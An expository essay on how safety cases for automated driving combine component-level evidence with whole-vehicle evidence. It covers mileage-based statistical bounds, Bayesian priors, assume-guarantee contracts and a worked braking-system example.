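# Component Evidence and Whole-System Evidence in Safety Arguments for Automated Driving

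## Driving systems, safety arguments and the two kinds of evidence

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, from monitoring the road to steering, braking and accelerating. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs a taxi service with such a system and no human at the wheel. Waymo (2026) reports more than 270 million miles driven this way by the end of June 2026. The driving stack is the software that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Whether and how a developer divides the stack into parts affects what anyone can show about its safety.

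With no driver on board to correct mistakes, the developer has to convince other people that the vehicle is safe enough. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that manufacturers need a convincing case both before and after release, and that it will come under scrutiny again in any liability suit. Regulators have begun to require such a case. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must demonstrate sound design through simulation, track tests and road trials, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) circulated a separate draft on vehicle approvals, UN Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

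### One pedestrian, three driving stacks

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h on a city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead.

In a modular stack, separately built parts handle the event in turn, each passing defined outputs to the next. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists the usual steps as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the scene. A detector in the perception part draws a box around the pedestrian and labels it "pedestrian". The prediction part extrapolates the box's motion and estimates that the person will be in the car's lane in about a second. The planner picks a trajectory, here hard braking within the lane, and the controller converts it into brake pressure. If the car still hits the pedestrian, an engineer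 can check the recorded outputs to find out whether the box was missing, the predicted path was wrong or the plan came too late.

Fixed interfaces also make it easier to replace a part. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, explain that engineers can assure each part independently, and update one without assuring the entire system again, provided that the part performs to its specification. But information is lost at the interfaces. As Kapse notes, a box and a label leave out the surrounding scene, such as the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone or that a school across the road has just let out. Prediction and planning are also hard to separate, because what the pedestrian does next depends partly on what the car does, so developers increasingly let the two feed into each other. Ullrich and colleagues warn that part-by-part assurance then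 reaches its limits, because the circular dependence can produce bad driving even when every value that crosses an interface is permissible.

An end-to-end model is a learned model that engineers train as one unit, from sensor input to a driving plan or command. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a 1989 road-following network with 29 units in its hidden layer. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, estimated in the conference talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that thirty seconds of input from eight cameras comes to roughly two billion tokens, the units a network processes, which the network reduces to two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. Between the video and the driving command, a pure end-to-end model produces only a long series of internal numbers, with no defined outputs, such as a box around a pedestrian, for an engineer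 to inspect.

Any detail in the video can affect the braking, including details for which nobody thought to build a detector, and this is an advantage for the developer. Elluswamy describes a Tesla that waited for chickens to cross a road and another that backed up and drove around geese that were standing still. The cars responded differently because of how the birds moved their legs, and building a "chicken leg detector" by hand would have been absurd. But Elluswamy also says in the talk that a network with so much input and so little output can learn spurious correlations. It might brake for the pedestrian because of some feature of the street that usually accompanied pedestrians in the training data, and then fail to brake on a street without that feature.

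A hybrid stack keeps the end-to-end training but adds defined intermediate outputs, separate checks, or both. The intermediate outputs are readable quantities such as detected objects or predicted paths. Engineers usually obtain them by auxiliary supervision, which means giving the model extra training targets besides the driving plan. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors, describes a design of this type. A shared network processes the sensor data, and a decoder turns its internal numbers into tracked objects and a map. The trajectory generator receives both the decoded objects and the internal numbers, and guardrails then test the trajectory against physics, drivable space and safety margins. In the pedestrian example, the system again has a box for the pedestrian, and a runtime checker, a separate part that tests each proposed plan before the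 car carries it out, can reject a path that runs through the box. However, the trajectory no longer depends only on the box, so the car may brake correctly even if the decoder missed the person.

Commercial systems in 2026 fall at different points between modular and end-to-end designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end-to-end but also outputs objects and road elements, followed by a separate onboard layer that validates each trajectory. Tesla describes a single end-to-end network that turns camera video and other sensor readings into the car's next action. GM says its design lies between the extremes, combining end-to-end learning with readable perception outputs and guardrails.

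The labels in this debate are imprecise. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, said that engineers can prompt the same Tesla network to output objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, so it is not strictly pure end-to-end, although only the control actions matter for driving the car. Commercial interest also affects how companies describe these designs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) criticised pure end-to-end designs as black boxes, but Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observed that the standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt also favour the company with the longest record.

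### Parts and wholes, insides and behaviour

Component evidence consists of test results or proofs about one part of the driving system. One example is a pedestrian detector's miss rate. Engineers run the detector on recordings in which people have marked every pedestrian, and calculate the fraction it fails to find. Another example is a robustness certificate, a proof that a network's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. The proof might cover every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel.

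Whole-system evidence is observations of how the complete vehicle behaves in simulation, on a track or on the road. The most familiar kind is crash statistics. Waymo estimates from its 270 million miles that at least 841 people avoided injuries they would otherwise have suffered. Another kind is simulated replays, and Elluswamy showed one that closely resembles the running example. A Tesla had passed rather close to a pedestrian, so the team rebuilt the scene in a learned simulator and put a newer driving network in control. The simulated Tesla began to move aside much earlier, as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car.

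That replay was a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it encounters next. In an open-loop test, engineers feed the system recorded data and compare its outputs with what a human driver did, but those outputs don't change what happens in the recording. If a planner brakes half a second late, an open-loop test shows a small numerical difference from the human driver, while a closed-loop test may show a collision.

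The difference between a part and the whole is easy to confuse with the difference between inspecting the inside of something and observing its behaviour. They are separate, and all four combinations occur:

| | Observing behaviour | Inspecting the inside |
|---|---|---|
| **One part** | Counting the pedestrians a detector misses | Computing a robustness certificate from a detector's internal parameters |
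| **The whole vehicle** | Counting injuries per million miles | Tracing the design to confirm that every trajectory passes through the runtime checker |

Measuring the miss rate is a black-box test, even though it concerns a part, because the engineer needs only the images and the detector's answers, not knowledge of how the detector works. An engineer can also learn things about a whole vehicle without driving it. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which sets out Waymo's method, gives the example of a blind spot that results from the type and placement of the sensors. An engineer can find such a blind spot from geometry alone. Researchers also try to interpret parts that look opaque. Engineers at the driverless-car company Motional and researchers at MIT have proposed a method for doing this with driving networks, called the Concept-Wrapper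 Network. So even when a stack has no modules, outside testing may not be the only option.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A test result supports a safety claim only if someone explains how it bears on safety. A safety argument is a structured case that links evidence to the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and its written form is often called a safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses three elements. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, evidence is what someone measured or proved, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Shufeng Chen and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve applied a safety argument to an end-to-end driving system.

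The pedestrian gives a small example with three levels of claim:

1. The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk on the streets where it is meant to drive.
   - 1.1. At 40 km/h, it stops before reaching a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead.
     - 1.1.1. Braking begins within 0.5 seconds of the pedestrian's appearance. *Evidence: timed runs of the stack on recorded scenes.*
     - 1.1.2. The brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second, every second. *Evidence: brake tests on a track.*

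Claim 1.1 follows from the two lowest claims by arithmetic. At 40 km/h the car covers 5.6 metres in the half second before it brakes and another 8.8 metres while braking, 14.4 in all, so it stops with only about half a metre to spare. If braking begins after 0.7 seconds instead, the car hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h. This is a small compositional argument, since it derives a claim about the vehicle from claims about its parts and how they connect. A developer could also support claim 1.1 with whole-system evidence, by sending a dummy out in front of the car on a test track a few hundred times.

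The step from 1.1 to the top claim is of a different type and much harder to defend. It requires many more claims like 1.1, covering cyclists, red lights, fire engines and so on, and some reason to believe that the list is complete. Chen and colleagues call this kind of step decomposition and the arithmetical one calculation. They also want anyone writing a safety case to record defeaters, which are counterarguments that the writer must either answer or openly accept as remaining risk. A wet road is an obvious defeater for 1.1, because the brakes may not perform on it as claimed in 1.1.2.

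### What counts as safe enough

The wet road is a defeater only if the car is meant to drive on wet roads. The operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Under the draft UN rules, a manufacturer has to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, and William Widen, a legal scholar, stress that a driverless car has to keep itself within such limits, which is otherwise the human driver's job. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they argue that the car also needs an acceptable response when an unforeseen event, such as a sudden downpour, puts it outside the domain at short notice.

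An acceptance criterion is the threshold that evidence must meet before a system may be released. Favarò and colleagues follow the international standards in distinguishing it from a validation target, the value a developer uses to argue that the system meets the criterion. A criterion might be a maximum rate of pedestrian injuries, and the corresponding target might be a number of test miles without a pedestrian injury. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a developer can derive the criterion from accident statistics in the target market, from the criteria for comparable established systems, or from an assessment of whether further risk reduction is feasible.

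Most public discussion compares a system's crash rate with that of human drivers, which is called the human benchmark. A system that does better has what the field calls positive risk balance. The result depends on which drivers the benchmark includes. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends using loss rates from the system's own operating domain rather than a national fatality figure, and mentions stricter options, such as comparing only with unimpaired drivers. A car that never leaves slow city streets would look good against a national fatality rate that includes rural highways at night, even if it drove badly.

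Positive risk balance differs from the standard in most of the formal rules, which is absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the main standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". That definition covers more than the total amount of harm. A fleet that injured 40 people over a distance in which human drivers would have injured 100 would have a clearly positive risk balance, but if 30 of the 40 were children getting off school buses, hardly anyone would call the risk reasonable.

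Koopman and Widen illustrate this with real incidents. One robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the victim underneath. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews, most of which would never appear in a crash rate. The US road safety regulator has also acted on specific behaviour, as in the recall of a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It has not historically considered a vehicle's overall risk balance in such decisions.

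Showing that each hazard is tolerable also doesn't guarantee that the whole vehicle is safe. Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, manufacturers who follow ISO 26262 analyse one hazard at a time and call the system safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks of the whole vehicle. A car with a few hundred individually tolerable hazards could therefore crash more often than human drivers do. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

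The draft global rules therefore contain both tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Sidley reports that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, so each developer has to propose thresholds and defend them to the authorities.

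A complete safety argument therefore needs different types of claims: that injuries stay below some rate across a whole fleet, that the car stops for a given pedestrian at a given distance, that no trajectory reaches the brakes unchecked, and that no group of people bears an unfair share of the harm. Which of these claims can component evidence support, and which can whole-system evidence support?

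## What crash-free miles can and cannot prove

Road miles are the most direct evidence for a claim about rates, such as that a fleet kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But human drivers in the United States kill someone only about once in 90 million miles, so a fleet can drive a very long way without a death and still have a higher death rate than human drivers.

### The zero-failure bound

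Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer with a clean record over n miles wants to rule out that the vehicle is bad and was merely lucky. The usual convention is that a vehicle with the unacceptable rate p should have had at most a 5% chance of such luck:

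(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so the developer needs about 3/p miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

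The 95% limits how often an unacceptable vehicle would pass the test. It is easily misread as the probability that this particular vehicle is acceptable. A different confidence level could also be chosen. The same formula appears in ISO 21448, the standard on hazards from systems that work as designed, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* notes that the standard prescribes no confidence level and uses 67% in its example. At 67%, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to about 100 million.

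A clean record is the cheapest case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for fleets that do crash:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
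| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to accumulate that many. A fleet that really is 20% better than human drivers would have an 80% chance of demonstrating it after 11 billion miles, but only a 50% chance after 5 billion.

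These figures depend heavily on the assumed 20%. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would be enough. The developer could allow up to two deaths in that distance, and the fleet would pass about 87% of the time. But the developer has to set the distance and the number of permitted deaths beforehand. If they plan for no deaths, have one, and then keep driving until the results look good, they give a bad vehicle extra chances to pass.

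Fleets have also grown much larger since 2016. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million in about 16 months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release, and I think that conclusion has held up better than the arithmetic about fleet size.

A fleet can collect miles without a human at the wheel only after release. In testing before release, a trained operator usually takes over when something is about to go wrong, so engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done if the operator hadn't.

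### What 200 million miles can show

Waymo publishes human crash rates for the kinds of streets it operates on, excluding freeways. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national range of about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical fleet that has driven 200 million miles. The last column gives the largest number of events for which a fleet no better than human drivers would have less than a 5% chance of recording that many or fewer.

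| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 200 million miles at the human rate | Most events that still show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 754 | 708 |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 322 | 292 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 42 | 31 |
| Death | 0.011 to 0.014 | 2.2 to 2.8 | Even zero is not enough |

Over 200 million miles, a fleet would have to improve on human drivers by 6% for injuries and 26% for serious injuries for the difference to be detectable. Even zero deaths over that distance would not be enough to show an improvement, because a fleet only as good as human drivers would have a 6 to 11% chance of the same record. Waymo has driven 271 million miles but still publishes no separate comparison for deaths, saying it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result in its areas.

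Minor crashes are frequent enough to count, but the data on human drivers are incomplete. Driverless fleets have to report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, whereas according to Waymo about 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes are never reported to the police. The two rates also need to use the same unit. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the human figure for crashes would make the fleet's crash rate look about 1.7 times as high as it should.

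Injuries accumulate much faster than deaths, but they can stand in for deaths only if the ratio between the two is the same for the automated fleet as for human drivers. The ratio could differ because an automated car might avoid nearly all the small collisions caused by inattention and still, very rarely, fail to detect something at full speed.

Splitting the miles by city quickly weakens the evidence. Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, while human drivers would have averaged about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would also have had none 30% of the time.

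The formula also holds only if the test miles resemble the miles the claim covers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Waymo's record on surface streets could not have shown whether those freeway rides were safe. Even if 1% of the 200 million miles ran through construction zones, 2 million miles there with no deaths would show only that the death rate was below 1.5 per million miles, a bound more than a hundred times the human average.

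### Mobileye's thirty billion miles

Three researchers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, made a more radical argument against using mileage as evidence of safety. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from a human rate of one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They assume that society will accept self-driving cars only if they are a thousand times safer, or one fatal accident per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, that is 30 billion miles. They write that the testing has to start over if a single line of the planning software then changes.

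Thirty billion crash-free miles are too few to show that a vehicle meets the stated target of one crash per 30 billion miles. A vehicle that only just missed the target would have roughly a 37% chance of driving that far without a crash. For 95% confidence, the developer would need 3/p crash-free miles, where p is the target crash rate per mile. That is 90 billion miles, or about four centuries of driving at 4 million miles a week.

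The thousandfold improvement is an assumption about what people will tolerate, which the paper supports by analogy with airbags and aviation. Its human death rate also looks too high, since one death per million hours at 30 miles per hour is 3.3 per 100 million miles, three times the figure that Kalra and Paddock used. The argument does show that no realistic fleet can demonstrate a rate of one death per billion hours by driving. If a developer's acceptance criterion is the human death rate, a large fleet can drive the required distance in a year or two, provided that the software stays the same.

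### When miles from an earlier release still count

Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists every software update, which may come weekly, and every change in the environment as potential reasons to discard earlier experience. If a fleet driving 4 million miles a week received a new release each week, human drivers would be expected to have about 15 injury crashes over the distance each release covered, but less than one serious-injury crash. Those miles could show that the release injures fewer people than human drivers do. Showing the same for serious injuries would take at least 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

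Engineers can sometimes show that a code change affects only part of the car's behavior. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore go too far when they justify the restart by saying that nobody can know whether the changed line has introduced a new failure. For example, if engineers change how long the car waits at stop signs in a modular stack, they can trace where the planner uses that value and establish that it has no effect elsewhere. The earlier miles then remain good evidence about how the car handles pedestrians who step out from behind vans, although the new waiting time slightly alters the traffic that the car meets afterwards.

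The Mobileye argument also applies to planning and control in particular. Engineers can check a detector on labeled recordings, but an open-loop test cannot capture how a planner's actions influence other road users. On this reasoning, engineers must restart the count of crash-free miles for a new planner but not for a new detector.

Retraining an end-to-end model changes perception and planning together. If engineers retrain it with more stop-sign examples, any of its parameters may change, and the car may start braking later for pedestrians. They can run the old and new models on the same recordings, and the two may almost always agree. But the recordings are only a sample, so the same 3/p arithmetic applies, whereas tracing a line of code also covers situations that nobody recorded.

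Modular stacks and single large models differ less sharply in practice, because modular stacks contain learned parts too. A retrained detector may fail on different pedestrians than its predecessor, and the fixed interface only limits how those failures reach the planner. The important difference is that engineers can establish the limits of a change less often with one large model.

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its releases. It argues that dividing them would reduce statistical power, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers also pool data from several manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far. Waymo assesses the safety of a new release separately, through its own pre-release process.

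A long pooled record may still be evidence about the process that produces the releases. If 40 releases in a row have turned out well, the next one probably will too, but the sample is then 40 releases, not 200 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, 40 successes show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 7% of releases are bad. Applying that limit to the next release assumes that it resembles the earlier ones, which it would not if the developer switched from a modular stack to an end-to-end model.

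### Adding what is known before the first mile

The 3/p formula treats a car with an independently verified emergency-braking system the same as a car with no such evidence. Bayesian inference can account for the difference. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible crash rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and when a fleet has had few or no deaths, the assumed shape of the prior largely determines the answer.

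Conservative Bayesian inference, already used in fields such as nuclear safety, offers a way around this. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, adapted it to self-driving cars by allowing for occasional failures during the test, which earlier versions did not. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended it to new software versions. The assessor states only a probability θ that the vehicle's crash rate is at most ε, the engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence after the test.

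For a clean record, the worst case turns out to be simple. With probability θ the vehicle only just meets the goal ε, and otherwise it only just misses the rate p that the developer wants to claim. The confidence after n clean miles is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, ε is a hundredth of that, and θ is 90%, the odds that the vehicle meets the goal start at 9 to 1. 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double them. Over 69 million miles, a vehicle that meets the goal has a 99% chance of no deaths, and a vehicle at the human rate has a 47% chance. A test with no deaths therefore multiplies the odds by 2.1, which is enough. The developer needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

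With other priors, the same formula gives very different distances:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

In the 90% case, most of the confidence comes from evidence gathered before the car reaches the road. The 69 million miles are weak evidence on their own, since almost half of all fleets with the human death rate would also drive that far without a death. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could come from simulation, or from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, combined with the historical share of similarly verified systems that proved free of faults. But 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is hard to justify with such evidence. For example, a subsystem that stops the car flawlessly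 on command does not help a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* argues that there is no standard method for turning expert knowledge or evidence from earlier programmes into a prior. Until there is one, it recommends a neutral prior that treats all crash rates as equally likely. With that prior, the required mileage is again the ordinary 3/p.

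In the 90% example, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the worst-case prior is one in which a good vehicle would have only one death per quadrillion miles, so any death is strong evidence of a bad vehicle. Incomplete records are also a problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that when logs record a safety monitor's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, even deliberately cautious use of those logs can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

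The extended method also replaces Mobileye's all-or-nothing restart with a mileage requirement that depends on how certain the assessor is that the new release is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old release has driven 69 million death-free miles under the 90% prior. The new release then needs no further miles if the assessor is fully certain, 19 million at 99% certainty, and 170 million at 80%.

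The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the old release needed from scratch, because the argument for the old release started from a strong prior about its safety, while the argument for the new one rests on an uncertain comparison with its predecessor. At 4 million miles a week, the required driving would take five weeks at 99% and ten months at 80%. A developer who can trace a change through one module has a better chance of justifying the 99% than one who has retrained the whole model and must infer from tests that nothing got worse.

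## How evidence about parts can yield a claim about the vehicle

Crashes are rare partly because several more common things have to go wrong at once. For example, an object has to be lying in the road, and the detector has to miss it. Engineers can measure how often each of these happens with much less data than they would need to count crashes, and then calculate a limit on the crash rate. Such a calculation is a compositional argument, and it needs four premises. For the pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, they might be:

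1. Each part meets its specification. The detector reports the pedestrian within 0.3 seconds, the planner orders full braking within another 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow the car as quickly as they did on the test track.
2. The specifications together imply the claim about the vehicle. With these delays and this braking, the car stops just short of the pedestrian.
3. Each part's assumptions hold once engineers connect the parts. The detector has as much computing power in the car as it had in the test.
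4. The operating domain is as described. The road is dry, the car travels no faster than 40 km/h, and pedestrians appear no closer than 15 metres.

Only the step from the specifications to the claim about the vehicle can be proved. The other premises are empirical, and the argument can fail even if every test result is correct. Suppose the detector shares a computer with other programs in the car and takes 0.5 seconds there instead of 0.3. Braking then begins 0.2 seconds later, and the car hits the pedestrian. The argument also supports only the claim that the engineers chose to prove. These premises do not cover the driver behind, who may not expect the car to stop, and some hazards arise only from such interactions in traffic.

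### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers can make the assumptions explicit by writing them into each part's specification. The specification then becomes a contract with an assumption A and a guarantee G: if A is true of the part's inputs and surroundings, G is true of its output. For a detector that feeds a planner, the argument has three steps:

- A₁ ⇒ G₁ (the detector fulfils its contract)
- G₁ ⇒ A₂ (the detector's guarantee covers what the planner assumes)
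- A₂ ⇒ G₂ (the planner fulfils its contract)

It follows that A₁ ⇒ G₂, meaning that if the detector's assumption holds on the road, so does the planner's guarantee. Engineers can check the detector and the planner separately, and only G₁ ⇒ A₂ concerns the connection between them.

That step can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that contracts are not enough if the interface does not preserve the meaning of the data passed across it. For example, a detector might report distances from a camera behind the windscreen while the planner treats them as distances from the front bumper. Each part would pass its own tests, but a planner that brakes only as hard as necessary would stop the car a metre or two too far forward.

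Contracts can also be probabilistic. If the detector breaks its contract in at most 0.1% of encounters and the planner in at most 0.01%, then at least one of them fails in at most 0.11% of encounters, whether or not the failures are related. These percentages depend on the conditions in which engineers measured them, so further proofs cannot extend a detection rate from daytime recordings to night driving.

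Feedback makes the reasoning harder because the planner's commands move the car, which changes what the camera records next. Suppose the detector works as long as the car drives smoothly, and the car drives smoothly as long as the detector works. Both statements would still be true if the detector failed and the car drove erratically. Engineers usually solve this by induction over time, showing that the car starts in a safe state and that if every guarantee has held so far, it will hold for one more step. Applying this to the mutual dependence of prediction and planning that Ullrich and colleagues describe would require a model of how other people on the road respond to the car.

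*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, test results and outside guarantees in one argument about a whole system. The main example is a simplified emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. The car uses the median of the three readings. When the conditions for both radar and laser hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate whatever the camera reports. The researchers proved this and ran their simulations on the remaining conditions. This gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing.

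That improvement depends on the manufacturers' guarantees, which the researchers assumed were true. In snow or behind a motorcycle, the proof no longer applies, and it matters whether the sensors tend to fail together.

### A braking system in numbers

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) presents a compositional argument for an even simpler vehicle. It drives at constant speed along a straight, one-way, single-lane road where stationary objects occasionally appear. A perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object several times a second. If an estimate falls below a threshold, the car brakes as hard as the road allows until it stops.

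For example, suppose the car travels at 72 km/h and needs 29 metres to stop, and the threshold is 50 metres. With ten estimates a second, it moves 2 metres between estimates. It therefore gets at least ten chances to notice an object between 50 and 29 metres away, and one success is enough. It crashes only if every estimate in that stretch is too high, which includes the case in which the system does not detect the object at all. The expected number of collisions is then

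collisions per km = objects per km × probability that the car fails to brake in time

The probability of failing to brake is difficult to estimate because the system's errors can be correlated across frames. If the system misses a grey mattress on grey asphalt at 50 metres, it is likely to miss it again at 48, for the same reason. Suppose the system misses an object in 10% of individual frames. Multiplying that probability across ten frames gives one complete miss in ten billion approaches, but this calculation assumes the errors are independent.

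Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore use the smallest of the individual miss probabilities:

P(no braking) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, p₁₀)

A system that misses the object in all ten frames also misses it in the frame where a miss is least likely, so missing all ten cannot be more likely than missing that one, however the errors are related. In the example, the limit is 10% instead of one in ten billion. Engineers can't simply estimate all ten probabilities and pick the lowest, because the lowest estimate may be low by chance. They can choose one frame in advance, such as the last one before it is too late to stop, or use the average probability over the frames, which is never lower than the minimum.

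Multiplying the two limits gives a limit on the collision rate. If there is less than one object per 100 km, and the system misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them in the chosen frame, then the car has fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 collisions per km, or one per 100,000 km. If engineers are 98% confident of one limit and 92% confident of the other, they can be at least 90% confident of the product, because the chance that either limit is wrong is at most 2% + 8% = 10%.

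The minimum can greatly overstate the risk, so failing to meet the limit does not show that the car is unsafe. To show that, Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities as if the errors were independent. This does not overstate the risk as long as an error in one frame doesn't make errors in the others less likely. They also allow for one extra frame. With eleven chances to detect each object and one object per 100 km, this method proves that the car has more than one collision per 100,000 km only if the system misses more than 53% of objects even in its best frame. The method for proving safety requires a miss rate below 0.1%. If the detector's miss rate is between 0.1% and 53%, neither method can show whether the car meets the limit unless engineers learn more about how the errors are related.

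### Where the savings come from

Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculated how much data the argument would need for a stricter target of one collision per million km. They split the target into two limits, one object per 1,000 km and one miss per 1,000 objects, and assumed the true rates are half those limits. The table compares their result with the distance a direct test would need under the zero-failure formula, which is ln(10) divided by one in a million.

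| | Evidence about parts | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers have to show | Under 1 object per 1,000 km and under 1 miss per 1,000 objects | Under 1 collision per million km |
| Data | 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 km of road observations | About 2.3 million km without a collision |
| Confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a car with the assumed true rates passes | About 64% | At least 56% |

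The compositional argument needs almost ninety times less driving, because showing that two rates are each below one in a thousand takes much less data than showing that one rate is below one in a million. If engineers retrain the detector, they have to repeat the perception samples but can reuse the road observations.

However, the perception samples can't come from ordinary driving. At the assumed rate of one object per 2,000 km, the 26,500 km would include only about 13 objects. Multiple frames of one object don't count as separate samples because their errors are related. Encountering 15,922 different objects by chance would take about 32 million km, fourteen times the distance of the direct test. Engineers would instead have to place objects on a track or in a laboratory, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest designed experiments for this.

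The savings therefore depend on the staged objects being as hard to detect as the real ones. If engineers stage boxes and tyres in daylight, but real objects include black ladders at night, the true miss rate could be ten times the measured one. The collision rate would then be ten times the calculated limit, even though both data sets were accurate. A direct test avoids this problem because the vehicle encounters real objects on the road.

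The example also leaves out much of driving. Nothing else on the road moves, and the detector treats each frame separately instead of tracking objects. Unnecessary braking does no harm in the model, so a car that braked hard at every frame would pass, even though another vehicle might run into it on a real road. Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and present the example as an illustration. To include unnecessary braking, they would measure how often the conditions that trigger it occur and how often the car then brakes unnecessarily, and model the distance to the vehicle behind.

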